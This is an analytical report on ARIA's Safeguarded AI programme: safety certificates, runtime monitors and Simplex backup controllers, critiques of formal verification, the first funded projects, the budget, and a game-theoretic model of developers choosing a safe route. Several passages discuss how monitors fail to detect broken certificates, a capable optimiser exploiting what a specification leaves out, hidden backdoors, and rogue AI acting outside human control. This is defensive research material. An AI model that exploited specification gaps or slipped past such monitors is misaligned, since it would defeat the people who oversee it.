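| 0.27 | 0.00013 | 0.00008 | Safe, but the proof fails |
| 0.30 | 0.00049 | 0.00028 | Unsafe, and the proof fails |

A better certificate exists for the middle row. If we subtract a constant so that the function is 0 at level 0, then rescale it so that it is 1 again at level 10, the bound equals the true risk. Few real systems have a formula for the true risk, so when a proof fails, engineers often can't tell whether to look for a better certificate or a better controller.

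Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, give a general way to handle such ranges by treating each unknown probability as a part of the system's state that never changes. Methods for finding ordinary certificates then work without modification. They also wrote software that searches for certificates and sorts the possible values of the unknowns into those that meet a requirement, those that don't, and those it can't decide. They tested it on three versions of a random walk along a line, each with at most two unknowns and barely larger than the machine in the example. In two versions, the software settled at least 87.5% of the possible values within three minutes. In the third, it had not done so after fifteen.

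### Certificates that a neural network learns

Nobody could find the right function for a national grid by guessing. For systems whose equations are polynomials, engineers can use standard optimisation to search for a polynomial certificate, but the computation required rises steeply as the polynomials grow. Researchers have therefore turned to neural networks, which can represent a much wider range of functions.

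*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes the usual method. A computer picks thousands of states at random, measures how badly the network's function violates the required inequalities at each one, and adjusts the network to reduce the violations. It can train the controller at the same time, so that the controller becomes easier to certify. But even when no violations remain, the inequalities have been shown to hold only at the states the computer picked. Up to this point the method is a form of testing, with the weakness that Dalrymple objected to in evaluations.

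To turn the trained function into a proof, someone has to show that the inequalities hold at all the other states too. One approach is to check a grid of points. If the function can't change faster than a known rate, and the inequalities hold at every grid point with enough to spare, they must also hold in between. But the number of points grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 points along each axis, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion. Another approach is to give the inequalities to a solver, a program that either proves them or finds a state where they fail. The computer adds each counterexample to the training data and tries again. A statistical approach takes the least computation, but it shows only that the inequalities very probably hold, or hold almost everywhere.

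So certificates are not always easy to check. One line of algebra checks $3^{x-10}$ at every level, but a neural network in many dimensions can be very hard to check, because the solver's work typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In the work that Dawson and colleagues surveyed, solvers had handled certificate networks of 16 and 30 neurons, while the survey's own example of a car with seven state variables used a network with two layers of 64. A solver could record its work as a list of small regions, each with its own bound, so that a simple program could confirm the result later, but the list may be extremely long.

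In the 2026 thesis, Ammann still called neural certificates a promising alternative, since an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. She planned for the toolkit to store certificates with the models they certify, along with any counterexamples, so that AI agents could use them in their next attempt.

A certificate can stop being valid after deployment if the world no longer behaves as the model assumed. To detect this, Giacobbe and colleagues recently built a monitor that, in effect, bets against the certificate. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes some of it on the certificate's number rising by more than the inequalities allow. If its total reaches 20 units, it raises an alarm. While the certificate is valid, the bets have no expected profit, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

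They tried this on 16 pairs of learned controllers and certificates after altering how the simulated systems behaved. Their best monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs, against about 11% for simpler ones. Some alterations may have left the certificates valid, so the monitor did not necessarily miss a failure in the other 57%. They measured detection more precisely on systems simple enough to calculate when a certificate had failed. In one, they weakened a controller by 5%, which broke the certificate at every step, yet each monitor detected the failure in fewer than half of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, every monitor detected the failure in every run, but typically after 1,300 to 2,300 observations.

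In the worked example, if the machine's upward probability were really 0.3 instead of 0.25, even a monitor that placed the best possible bets would need roughly 470 moves to detect the error. A typical run lasts only two or three moves, so detection would take nearly 200 runs, and by then there would be about a 5% chance that the machine had already failed.

### A monitor and a backup controller

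Engineers can check each action just before the system takes it, instead of proving in advance that a controller is safe in every situation. They have long done this with the Simplex architecture. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a monitor watches an unverified advanced controller and switches to a simpler backup when a safety violation is imminent. In the traditional version, engineers must first prove the backup safe, which is difficult for complicated systems.

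Dalrymple pointed to a variant that removes this requirement. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the monitor checks a complete escape plan at every step. Suppose a driverless car's advanced controller proposes to accelerate. The backup controller draws up a plan that starts with that acceleration and ends with the car parked at the roadside. If the monitor can confirm in time that the whole plan is safe, the car accelerates and the monitor stores the rest of the plan. Otherwise, the car follows the plan the monitor stored a moment earlier.

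The proof of safety is short. The car starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces a plan only with one it has checked, so the car always has a safe plan to follow. The proof holds even if both controllers are faulty, as long as the monitor and its model of the car are correct.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on 15 simulated F-16 fighters all heading for the same point, a system with 240 state variables. The backup used neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. When these networks flew the 15 aircraft without a monitor, two collided. With the monitor, no two aircraft came closer than 1,500.5 feet, against a required minimum of 1,500.

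That is a far larger system than the random walks, but the task was easier because the simulation had no random disturbances. The monitor could check a plan by simulating it once. With disturbances, it has to account for every state the system could reach. In another test, it did this in about two milliseconds for seven simple robots with 28 variables, but Mehmood and colleagues considered such calculations intractable for large nonlinear systems.

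When failures are random, the risks add up across actions. If the chance of a failure over a million actions must stay below 1 in 10,000, the risk per action can average only about 1 in 10 billion.

The design also needs a safe state to fall back on. A car can park, but a power grid has to keep running, so its backup must be a more cautious controller that still balances supply and demand. Dalrymple planned for such backups, which would perform somewhat less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations, though someone would still have to find the certificates for them.

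## Can a model of the physical world support a guarantee?

A checker can confirm that a proof follows from a world model, but not that the model matches the world. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on this gap. It argues against Dalrymple and colleagues and against an earlier, bolder proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

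One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail. Their proof did not cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

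Dickson also thought that most advocates of guaranteed safe AI were hoping for failure rates of 0%. That is unfair to Dalrymple, whose sample specification allowed a risk of up to 1 in 10,000. But Dickson's objection still applies, because a bound of 1 in 10,000 is also only a result about the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested a simple way to account for errors in the model. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A system that someone has proved safe for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If the proof itself allows a risk of $p$, the total is roughly

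$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) \le p + n\epsilon$$

A grid controller that acts once a minute for a year takes 525,600 steps. To keep $n\epsilon$ below 1 in 10,000, $\epsilon$ must be below about 1 in 5 billion. Establishing this with 95% confidence by watching one grid would take about 30,000 years without an error. The formula is pessimistic, since it treats every error in the model as a disaster. Still, anyone who quotes a very small risk needs a reason to trust the model besides its track record.

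Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered such a reason in the comments on Dickson's essay. He argued that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday life and that engineers have formal models grounded in them. Another commenter replied that engineers rarely derive one level of description from the one below. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not work out how water freezes under pressure. Engineers instead measure things and build in a margin for whatever they don't understand.

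Omohundro's other example was bridges. Engineers have precise rules for designing them, and a proof assistant could certify that a design follows those rules. Such a proof would be useful, but it would establish less than the original claim because it would only be about the design. Confidence that these bridges stay up would still come from experience and experiment.

### Missing data and chaotic systems

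Dickson's hardest case is a machine that makes DNA to order. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argued, someone would have to simulate years of the virus's activity inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody has the data to describe the body's starting state. When Google scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes. The engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compared the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

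One commenter objected that Dickson had made the task harder than it needed to be. The makers of a DNA synthesiser could instead prove that it cannot produce certain known pathogens, using a list of those pathogens and a model of the machine, but no model of the body. However, the proof would not cover a dangerous virus that nobody has listed.

The more general reply is over-approximation, which means using a model that allows everything the real system might do and some things it can't. If nothing the model allows is unsafe, the real system is safe too, and nobody needs exact data. ARIA's description of the theory work lists sound over-approximation of many domains as a goal.

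But a cautious model can make a proof impossible. Suppose a cable that can carry 300 kilowatts serves 100 homes, and the model allows each home to draw up to 10 kilowatts. The worst case is 1,000 kilowatts, so the proof fails, even if the homes never actually draw more than 200 kilowatts in total. The modeller can make the proof work by assuming that too few homes peak at once to overload the cable, but then she needs data to support that assumption.

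Chaotic systems raise a different problem, because tiny differences in their starting state grow until forecasts that began almost identically have nothing in common. Better data therefore lets us forecast only slightly further ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues replied that a model should include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker where forecasts are poor. They also argued that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This doesn't follow, because a planner can correct its course as it goes and needs only one route that works, whereas a proof has to cover every case in advance.

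Their last reply is that a model at least makes its assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write models, but it doesn't show that anyone can write one accurate enough for a guarantee.

A better answer is that a certificate can prove limits on a system's behaviour without forecasting it. A commenter gave the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys $m\,d^2x/dt^2 = -kx$. Its energy, $E = \tfrac12 mv^2 + \tfrac12 kx^2$, never changes, so its distance from the centre cannot exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. The same approach works for some chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast solutions of the Lorenz equations, a textbook example of chaos, far into the future, but mathematicians can prove that the solutions stay within a bounded region.

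### People, and harms that nobody listed

Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and understandable, and noted that such a model would itself be a general AI. They proposed treating human behaviour like other Knightian uncertainty, by proving safety for every behaviour in a stated set. This works well when some drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars, because the modeller doesn't need to know how many will.

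She does need to decide what to leave out. If the set includes a lorry driver who swerves across the road without warning, no car can be guaranteed to avoid a crash. If it excludes that driver, the guarantee holds only while other people behave within limits that the modeller chose. For a chatbot, even deciding whose behaviour belongs in the model is hard because, as Dickson pointed out, a user might post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to anyone.

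Some harms are missing from the specification. A programmer in the comments imagined trying to prove that a program will never send a series of requests that each look innocent but together trigger an undiscovered bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The program's author can prove that it does what she wants, but to prove that it harms nothing else, she would need to know every way the rest of the internet can break.

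Omohundro proposed verifying the infrastructure instead, so that the server is safe whatever anyone sends it. The server should also refuse an AI's requests unless the AI supplies a proof that it is following the rules. The plan is sensible, but the owners of every system that an AI might damage would have to carry it out. Dalrymple's workflow reduces the problem by giving each AI one task. A controller that can only send instructions to power stations can do fewer unexpected things than a program with free access to the internet.

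Even for a single task, a capable optimiser will exploit whatever the specification leaves out. If the specification counts a person as harmed only after six hours without heating, a controller that saves money by cutting people off for five and a half hours at a time would satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues accepted that, for this reason, specifications may need to be highly accurate.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This may matter less for certificates, because a solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check once someone has found it, though an easy check doesn't help if the specification is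 wrong.

### Adversaries outside the model

Anyone can check the certificate, but a buyer also needs to know that her machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson pointed out that it might have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor, which she could rule out only by inspecting it thoroughly and repeatedly. Few people can do this, and someone who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect it at all.

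Knightian sets help against an attacker only if the modeller has listed the attacker's options, such as which substation to hit. Omohundro hoped that infrastructure could detect attempts to push it beyond the conditions where its models hold. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly wanted people to be able to monitor the model while the system runs, and suggested that a specification based on known physics should forbid the system from leaving the conditions where that physics applies.

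Monitoring works better for detecting slow changes than for stopping attacks, because an attacker may need only one successful action. The monitors that Giacobbe and colleagues tested typically needed more than a thousand observations to detect that someone had weakened a controller by 20%.

### Choosing domains that can be modelled

In his August 2024 call for applications projects, Dalrymple dealt with several of these objections by narrowing the choice of domain. He set out seven criteria:

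- The problem should come in versions of increasing size and difficulty.
- It should be "known in principle", so that the main obstacle is the number of moving parts and not unsolved science or things that are hard to measure.
- It should be "predictable in principle", which rules out systems that chaos overwhelms.
- A lack of reliability should be what is holding AI back.
- The data should be free of systemic bias, or the team should have a plan to deal with it.
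- Full deployment should be worth billions of pounds.
- People should already have some way of handling the problem, for comparison.

Accepting the second and third criteria means conceding much of Dickson's case. He argued that no one would obtain guarantees against threats that are hard to model, which he thought included most or all of the AI threats of greatest concern. The criteria exclude such threats and leave problems like balancing an electricity grid. A guarantee for such a problem could be valuable, but it would not show that anyone can guarantee an AI won't help design a virus.

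Dalrymple's list of possible domains was looser than his criteria. It included weather prediction, which is very sensitive to starting conditions, and personalised education, which depends on how people learn. He left out verified software, though he called it highly suitable, because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable.

### What the first projects built

Nine research teams took part in the first phase of the applications arm. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes this work as covering infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. In its call, ARIA had asked for test problems, access to data, evaluation methods and a credible path to deployment. None of the listed measures of progress required a proof. ARIA later cancelled the second phase, which was meant to produce working prototypes and products.

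HASH, a software start-up, worked on pharmaceutical supply chains with Oxford's computer science department. In 2025 it held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes synthetic data for trying out solutions and a library of supply-chain processes, which the team and its partners translated into mathematical models.

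One proposed system would monitor medicines that must stay cold. Its world model would include the weather along the route, possible reroutes and how quickly the product spoils. The safety requirements include never recommending an action that makes overheating or freezing more likely, and always detecting a temperature breach. No controller can guarantee detection, because a faulty sensor may report 5°C while a vaccine freezes. Someone would have to add sensor failures to the model and replace "always" with a probability. HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, allowed for a probability in a later post on a project notebook hosted by the research lab Ink & Switch.

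The post also describes Petrinaut, an open-source library that HASH now uses in its platform. Petrinaut handles Petri nets whose tokens carry changing quantities. A token might represent a batch of vaccine that moves from a lorry to a warehouse while its temperature drifts at random. Such nets can describe nearly any mixture of sudden and continuous change, so HASH has a plausible way to write the models.

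Filling them in has been harder, and HASH found that access to usable data was the most consistent barrier. Suppliers were sometimes unable or unwilling to share their data, and much of the reasoning behind important decisions existed only in experts' heads. The team could build prototypes with synthetic data instead of company records, but still needed real data to validate them. Supply chains seem to pass the "known in principle" test because they involve no major scientific unknowns, but the companies that run them often haven't recorded how they work.

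HASH reported no safety proofs from this work. It planned pilots for 2026 and expected most companies to start by organising their data and to automate decisions only at the end. Many of the people it interviewed didn't want full automation soon. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview published in June, Vilkinsons still described moving into real-world applications as a goal for the coming year.

The second project, SAGEflex, started from a much better model, because the equations for how power flows through a local network are well established. Engineers at Oxford wanted to coordinate home batteries, heat pumps and small generators without a central controller. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* gives the project's dates as February 2025 to May 2026. The project aimed to create test problems, build a software platform and extend the platform to the gatekeeper workflow.

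Its main published result is a training method. Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026), in *GradMAP*, simulated 1,000 devices on a standard test network. Each had its own small neural network, which saw only local information such as prices, the time and the voltage nearby. In simplified form, training minimised

$$\text{average}\Big[\text{cost} + \sum_r \lambda_r V_r\Big]$$

where each $V_r$ measures how badly the devices break one kind of limit, and $\lambda_r$ is the penalty for doing so. The computer raised a penalty for as long as violations of that kind continued. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card. Over 31 test days the devices ran about 12% more cheaply than under a simple fixed policy.

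But the controllers did not always stay within the limits. Voltage was supposed to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its normal value. On one test day it reached 1.0862 when training had ignored the limits, and 1.0595 when training had penalised violations. Penalising violations removed about three-quarters of the excess and raised the day's cost by 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724. If a specification forbade any breach, even the second controller would fail in its own simulation, whether or not that simulation was accurate.

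The method only penalises violations on average, and Zhou and colleagues didn't claim a safety proof. Getting one would be difficult, even though each network has only 16 hidden neurons, about the size that solvers have handled. The voltage at any point depends on what all 1,000 devices do, so a proof would have to cover 16,000 neurons and the power-flow equations together.

The PSAL Oxford research group's project page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists one other key output, a study of how AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by adjusting their power use. Neither output is the planned extension to the gatekeeper workflow.

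The third project had the shortest route to a proof. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, also at Oxford, planned to check AI systems that automate business processes, using an existing program called PRISM. PRISM can calculate the chance of a bad outcome from a model in which the chance of each step is known. When the University of Oxford announced the project, the team planned to build a workflow around PRISM, test automated systems against safety benchmarks and try the methods with companies.

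Even an exact calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. Suppose a company's records show that an AI wrongly approved 10 of 10,000 invoices. The true error rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. If the limit is 10 in 10,000, PRISM can't determine whether the system is safe without more data.

First-phase teams could find out whether a domain was ready for a guarantee, and HASH did so fairly thoroughly. Its findings support the complaint about missing data, even though its domain was chosen partly to avoid that problem. SAGEflex shows that finding a controller that provably obeys its limits is a separate problem, even with a good model. The programme had planned to certify a controller and use it on a physical system in the second phase, which was cancelled. ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few. But the central claim about the physical world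 will remain untested unless one of those teams runs a certified controller on real equipment and compares its failures with the proved bound.

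## How was the money committed, and what could still be stopped?

ARIA could cancel the second phase of the applications arm cheaply because it hadn't yet hired anyone for it. About half of the programme's £59m was still uncommitted in November 2025, when Dalrymple explained his decision to drop the machine-learning arm. Most of the other half was in contracts for the toolkit.

Dalrymple published six calls for proposals before then:

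| Date of call | Work | Most ARIA would spend | Teams sought | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Theory | £3.5m | 10–16 | Until September 2025 |
| August 2024 | Applications, first phase | £5.4m | About 10 | 12–15 months |
| October 2024 | Social and institutional questions | £3.4m | 2–6 | Up to 18 months |
| February 2025 | Software and interfaces | £14.2m | 3–6 | 27 months for software, 30 for interfaces |
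| April 2025 | Machine learning, first phase | £1m | Up to 5 | 3.5 months |
| June 2025 | Machine learning, second phase | £18m | 1 | Start of 2026 to end of 2027 |

### Theory first

Dalrymple began with theory because, he wrote, most of the programme thesis depended on whether this work made progress. The first round would use at most 6% of the budget, so ARIA could have stopped with nearly all of it unspent if the mathematicians had found that no common language was possible.

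Dalrymple asked each team to choose one problem that might prove critical, rather than design the whole language, and to say in advance what would count as solving it. Twice a year, ARIA would survey the teams confidentially, partly to learn whose results the others were using. It would then choose a lead author to write a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages in a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026. Dalrymple estimated that this phase would cost £1.9m and planned to decide in March 2025 whether to go ahead with it.

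By August 2026, ARIA's public list of the theory teams Dalrymple had recruited contained 22 projects, more than the 10 to 16 he had expected. The often-repeated "£3.5m for 22 projects" therefore combines a 2024 spending limit with a 2026 count, which may include teams that joined in the second phase. It implies an average of £159,000, but the awards were very uneven. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* lists £682,000 for Sam Staton's work on categorical probability, £234,000 for Alessandro Abate's on certificates for AI agents, and £85,000 for Nobuko Yoshida's on communication protocols, about £1m in total. If the other 19 projects shared the remaining £2.5m, they averaged about £130,000 each, which might pay for one researcher for a year or two.

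Judging by their titles, the projects divide roughly like this:

| Field | Projects | Marked closed by August 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 9 | 2 | David Jaz Myers's double categorical systems theory |
| Verification of probabilistic systems and neural networks | 8 | 3 | Mirco Giacobbe's supermartingale certificates |
| Other | 5 | 2 | Amar Hadzihasanovic's Petri nets |

The first two groups overlap, since three of the nine category-theory titles also mention probability. Even so, the largest group studies how models fit together, and fewer people worked directly on proving things about them, as one would expect of a programme whose first product was to be a language.

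A "closed" project didn't necessarily fail, because the first round of contracts was due to end in September 2025 anyway. The number still active almost a year later, 15, is more informative, because ARIA must have given those projects more time, and presumably more money. The second phase therefore seems to have gone ahead in some form. This seems to conflict with the report on Baez's blog that Dalrymple had released all but a few teams from the main project by November 2025. Both can be true if the released teams kept their grants but no longer had to contribute to the common language.

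### Users second, and the question of who sets the limits

The first applications work came next because Dalrymple had moved it up after early feedback. In the August 2024 call, he said the teams' test problems would serve as benchmarks for the whole programme.

ARIA funded nine applications teams, so the £5.4m limit allowed an average of £600,000 each. But the teams started rather late. The call gave November or December 2024 as the starting date, and SAGEflex, the project on local electricity networks, didn't begin until February 2025, a month before Dalrymple was due to decide on the second phase of theory. The applications teams therefore had almost no chance to influence whether the theorists would get a second year, though they could influence how it was spent.

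Dalrymple planned to choose two to four teams to work full-time for the second phase of applications. The budget was £8.4m in the summary of his call and £8.2m on a later page. The sums below use the higher figure.

In the third call, Dalrymple offered £3.4m for work on how groups could agree on acceptable levels of risk and how society could govern the resulting systems. Mathematics can't settle whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, so someone has to decide, and the people who bear the risk may disagree. He reserved another £1m for studying the social effects of safeguarded AI, with a call expected around late 2026, when there might be systems to study.

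Dalrymple chose six teams, the most the call allowed. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studies how to combine conflicting safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on public deliberation about specifications. Cullen O'Keefe's team at the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that follows the law. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations works on the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI. Dalrymple had suggested that teams in this group might stress-test the rules of the non-profit that was to run the machine-learning arm, but they couldn't because ARIA never chose a non-profit.

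### Software for an unfinished language

The February 2025 call was the first large commitment. Dalrymple offered £14.2m, more than the three earlier calls combined, to teams that would turn the theorists' language into professional software. The software would store models, track changes to them, check proofs in several formats (including Lean), and let people and AI assistants edit the same model. If work started in June 2025 as planned, the software teams would finish around September 2027 and the interface teams around the end of that year.

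He published this call a month before the theory review was due. Applicants had until 9 April to reply, so ARIA wasn't yet bound, and a bad review could have stopped the awards. But the programme's end date was fixed, so he couldn't have waited for the theorists to finish before hiring software teams. The theorists were due to hand over a full definition of the language in September 2026, and teams that started then would have had only about 15 months before the programme ended.

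ARIA would review each team after 12 months and close any project that had no viable way forward. If the work had started on time, that review would have fallen in June 2026, three months before the theorists were due to deliver. ARIA would therefore judge the software teams mainly on how well they had worked out what the theorists needed. A team could pass before anyone knew whether its software could run the finished language. The interface teams faced a more practical test, since they had to design and try out a few interfaces in the first year.

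The toolkit also depended on the machine-learning arm. The delivery plan Dalrymple published in April 2025 called for the machine-learning organisation to approve the software requirements in May 2026 and to maintain the code after the software teams finished. When he dropped that arm, the toolkit lost its most demanding customer and its future maintainer, but its contracts stayed in place.

### An £18m award that ARIA never made

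Dalrymple wanted one organisation to do all the machine-learning work, and he divided the funding to reduce the risk of choosing badly. In the first phase, each team would get money for one or two people to spend 3.5 months preparing a full proposal. He then opened the £18m competition on 25 June 2025 to those teams and anyone else, with a deadline of 1 October.

The winner had to be a British non-profit with a board whose sole duty was to see that its technology served society at large. Companies and universities couldn't hold the award themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do so. Dalrymple thought the technology could do serious damage if it leaked or someone misused it, so he allowed applicants up to 40 pages to describe their organisation but only 10 for their research plan. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6m from other funders.

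The competition's £18m was almost a third of the programme's budget, and Dalrymple had warned from the start that he might award it to no one. He stopped the competition before choosing a winner because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. In his November interview with ARIA, he admitted it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. When he told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately.

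By dividing the award, ARIA limited its spending to £1m before it had to decide about the other £18m. Dalrymple attributed his change of mind to how quickly frontier models had improved, not to anything in the proposals, and he would have seen that improvement without paying for proposals. The main benefit of the first phase was probably that it delayed the larger commitment. If ARIA had awarded the £18m in early 2025, it would have had a newly founded organisation to close or redirect.

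### The position in November 2025

The ledger below uses the sums in the funding calls, which are upper limits, so the actual contracts may have come to less. It also assumes that the second phase of theory work was under way, as the 15 active projects suggest, and that the software teams had signed their contracts.

| Work | Contracted | Only planned |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, both phases | £5.4m | – |
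| Software and interfaces | £14.2m | – |
| Social and institutional questions | £3.4m | £1.0m |
| Machine learning | £1.0m | £18.0m |
| Applications | £5.4m | £8.4m |
| Not assigned to any of these | – | £2.2m |
| **Total** | **£29.4m** | **£29.6m** |

The £2.2m is the £59m budget minus the total for every phase in the calls. ARIA may have meant it for workshops and other shared costs, or kept it in reserve. If the second phase of theory was not yet under contract, the contracted total falls to £27.5m, or 47% of the budget.

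ARIA had signed contracts for all of the £19.6m for theory, software and interfaces, but for only 39% of the money for applications and about 5% of the money for machine learning. The machine-learning arm, which Dalrymple cancelled, was therefore by far the cheapest to cancel. That may not be why he kept the toolkit, since someone who ignored past spending entirely might have made the same choice. But keeping the machine-learning arm and closing the toolkit would have required ARIA to break or wind down many contracts and then sign the largest contract of all.

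ARIA could stop funding the software and interface teams after a 12-month review, so their £14.2m was only partly committed. If the teams spent the money evenly, about £8m of it would fall after the review. Together with the money that was only planned, that makes about £38m, nearly two-thirds of the budget, that ARIA could still have redirected by the middle of 2026. ARIA could also end a project earlier if the team missed its milestones. When ARIA announced that Ammann would take over the programme Dalrymple had founded, it said that the contracts, funding and objectives of the toolkit teams would stay the same.

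### Do the later awards fit?

ARIA freed £26.4m by cancelling the second phases of machine learning and applications. It has since awarded £22m to eight cybersecurity projects, bringing the contracted total to £51.4m and leaving £7.6m uncontracted.

Taken at face value, the public figures for the next funding round do not fit within the programme's budget. In November 2026, ARIA's *Funding* page advertised a rolling cybersecurity call worth £20m, for three to six teams at roughly £2.5m to £3.5m each. If this is new money, the programme's commitments could reach £71.4m, which is £12.4m more than its stated budget. Even three teams at £2.5m each would cost £7.5m, nearly all the remaining budget, including the £1m set aside for studying social effects and anything ARIA hoped to spend on extending the first applications projects.

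There are a few ways to reconcile them. ARIA may have increased the budget without updating the headline figure, or another programme may be covering part of the cost. In a list of its planned spending, ARIA (2026) puts a rolling call under both Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, a £49.8m programme on how AI agents can deal with one another securely.

The most likely explanation is that the £20m was the budget of the original cybersecurity call and was carried over into the advertisement for the rolling one. The eight awards average £2.75m, which is within the advertised range for a single team. ARIA's archive of Dalrymple's calls describes the rolling round as a route for "a small number of projects" that may produce no awards in some quarters. If this explanation is right, ARIA has already spent slightly more than the £20m, and what remains of the £59m would pay for two or three more teams.

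## Did the plan need AI developers to wait for it?

The most ambitious version of the plan did. A proof that a grid controller is safe helps the grid's operator whatever anyone else does, but it doesn't stop a company elsewhere from building something dangerous. In his "most aspirational theory of change", Dalrymple hoped that rival developers would use superhuman AI only with safety guarantees until that AI had built up the world's defences against rogue AI, meaning AI that acts outside human control. His examples of defences in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* include software without exploitable bugs and monitors that look for new pathogens on airliners.

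He thought such an agreement would become rational if scientists agreed that the safe route was feasible, that it could produce strong enough defences in under 15 years, and that developers would meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would bring them. He judged that people in 2024 expected the route to take 30 years and earn developers 3%. He hoped a successful programme would change those estimates to 13 years and 6%, and he expected the actual results to be even better.

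### A game with two developers

Dalrymple tested this idea in an appendix to the thesis, with a game between two developers. Each must choose either the safe route, with its guarantees and its delay, or the mainstream route, which means building the most powerful AI it can by ordinary methods. An accident is worth 0 to both developers. Winning the race with mainstream AI that causes no accident is worth 1. He also assumed the following:

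- The mainstream route has a 50% chance of ending in an accident, and the safe route 0.6%.
- The safe route takes ten years, during which it yields 16.9% of the value of unconstrained AI.
- Two developers who make the same choice are equally likely to win. A safe developer who races a mainstream one wins 5% of the time.
- Losing to a mainstream rival leaves a developer with 10% of the winner's value. Losing to a safe rival leaves it with 99%, because the safe winner would share the benefits.

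The cost of waiting depends on how much less people value money they will receive later. Dalrymple used 5.33% a year, the main American interest rate at the time. At that rate, about 59.5% of the value of a permanent income comes from the years after the first ten. A safe developer keeps all of that and 16.9% of the rest:

$$\alpha = 0.595 + 0.169 \times 0.405 \approx 0.663$$

The four expected payoffs follow:

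$$\begin{aligned}
\text{both safe:}\quad & 0.994 \times \tfrac12(0.663 + 0.657) \approx 0.66\\
\text{both mainstream:}\quad & 0.5 \times \tfrac12(1 + 0.1) \approx 0.28\\
\text{mainstream against safe:}\quad & 0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.994 \times 0.657 \approx 0.51\\
\text{safe against mainstream:}\quad & 0.05 \times 0.994 \times 0.663 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \approx 0.08
\end{aligned}$$

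If the rival chooses the safe route, a developer gets 0.66 by doing the same and 0.51 by choosing the mainstream route. If the rival chooses the mainstream route, the developer gets 0.28 by doing the same and 0.08 by choosing the safe route. Each developer therefore does best by matching the other, so both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, in which neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but must settle for a hare if either doubts the other.

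The model shows that developers could rationally agree to wait, but not that they would. On these payoffs, a developer should choose the safe route only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do so. With the beliefs Dalrymple hoped to create (13 years and 6%), that threshold rises to 87%. With the beliefs he attributed to people in 2024, both developers would get about 0.23 from the safe route, less than the 0.28 they would get from racing, so they wouldn't want an agreement even if someone could enforce it.

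Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that the stag hunt required some way for developers to know whether others were following the same path. This was one reason for making the toolkit open source. He imagined it as a global platform on which rivals could check one another's certificates. But a certificate covers only the system that a rival chooses to show, so it can't prove that the rival has no other system.

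### How dangerous must the mainstream route be?

Let $q$ be the chance of an accident on the mainstream route. If we leave every other assumption alone, defecting against a safe rival pays $0.95(1-q) + 0.033$, and staying safe pays 0.656. The two are equal when

$$q = 1 - \frac{0.656 - 0.033}{0.95} \approx 0.344$$

Below about 34%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers prefer mutual safety to a race, but each does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

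| Accident risk, mainstream route | Both safe | Defect against a safe rival | Both mainstream | Safe against a mainstream rival | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | No conflict: safe is always better |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.08 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.11 | Prisoner's dilemma |
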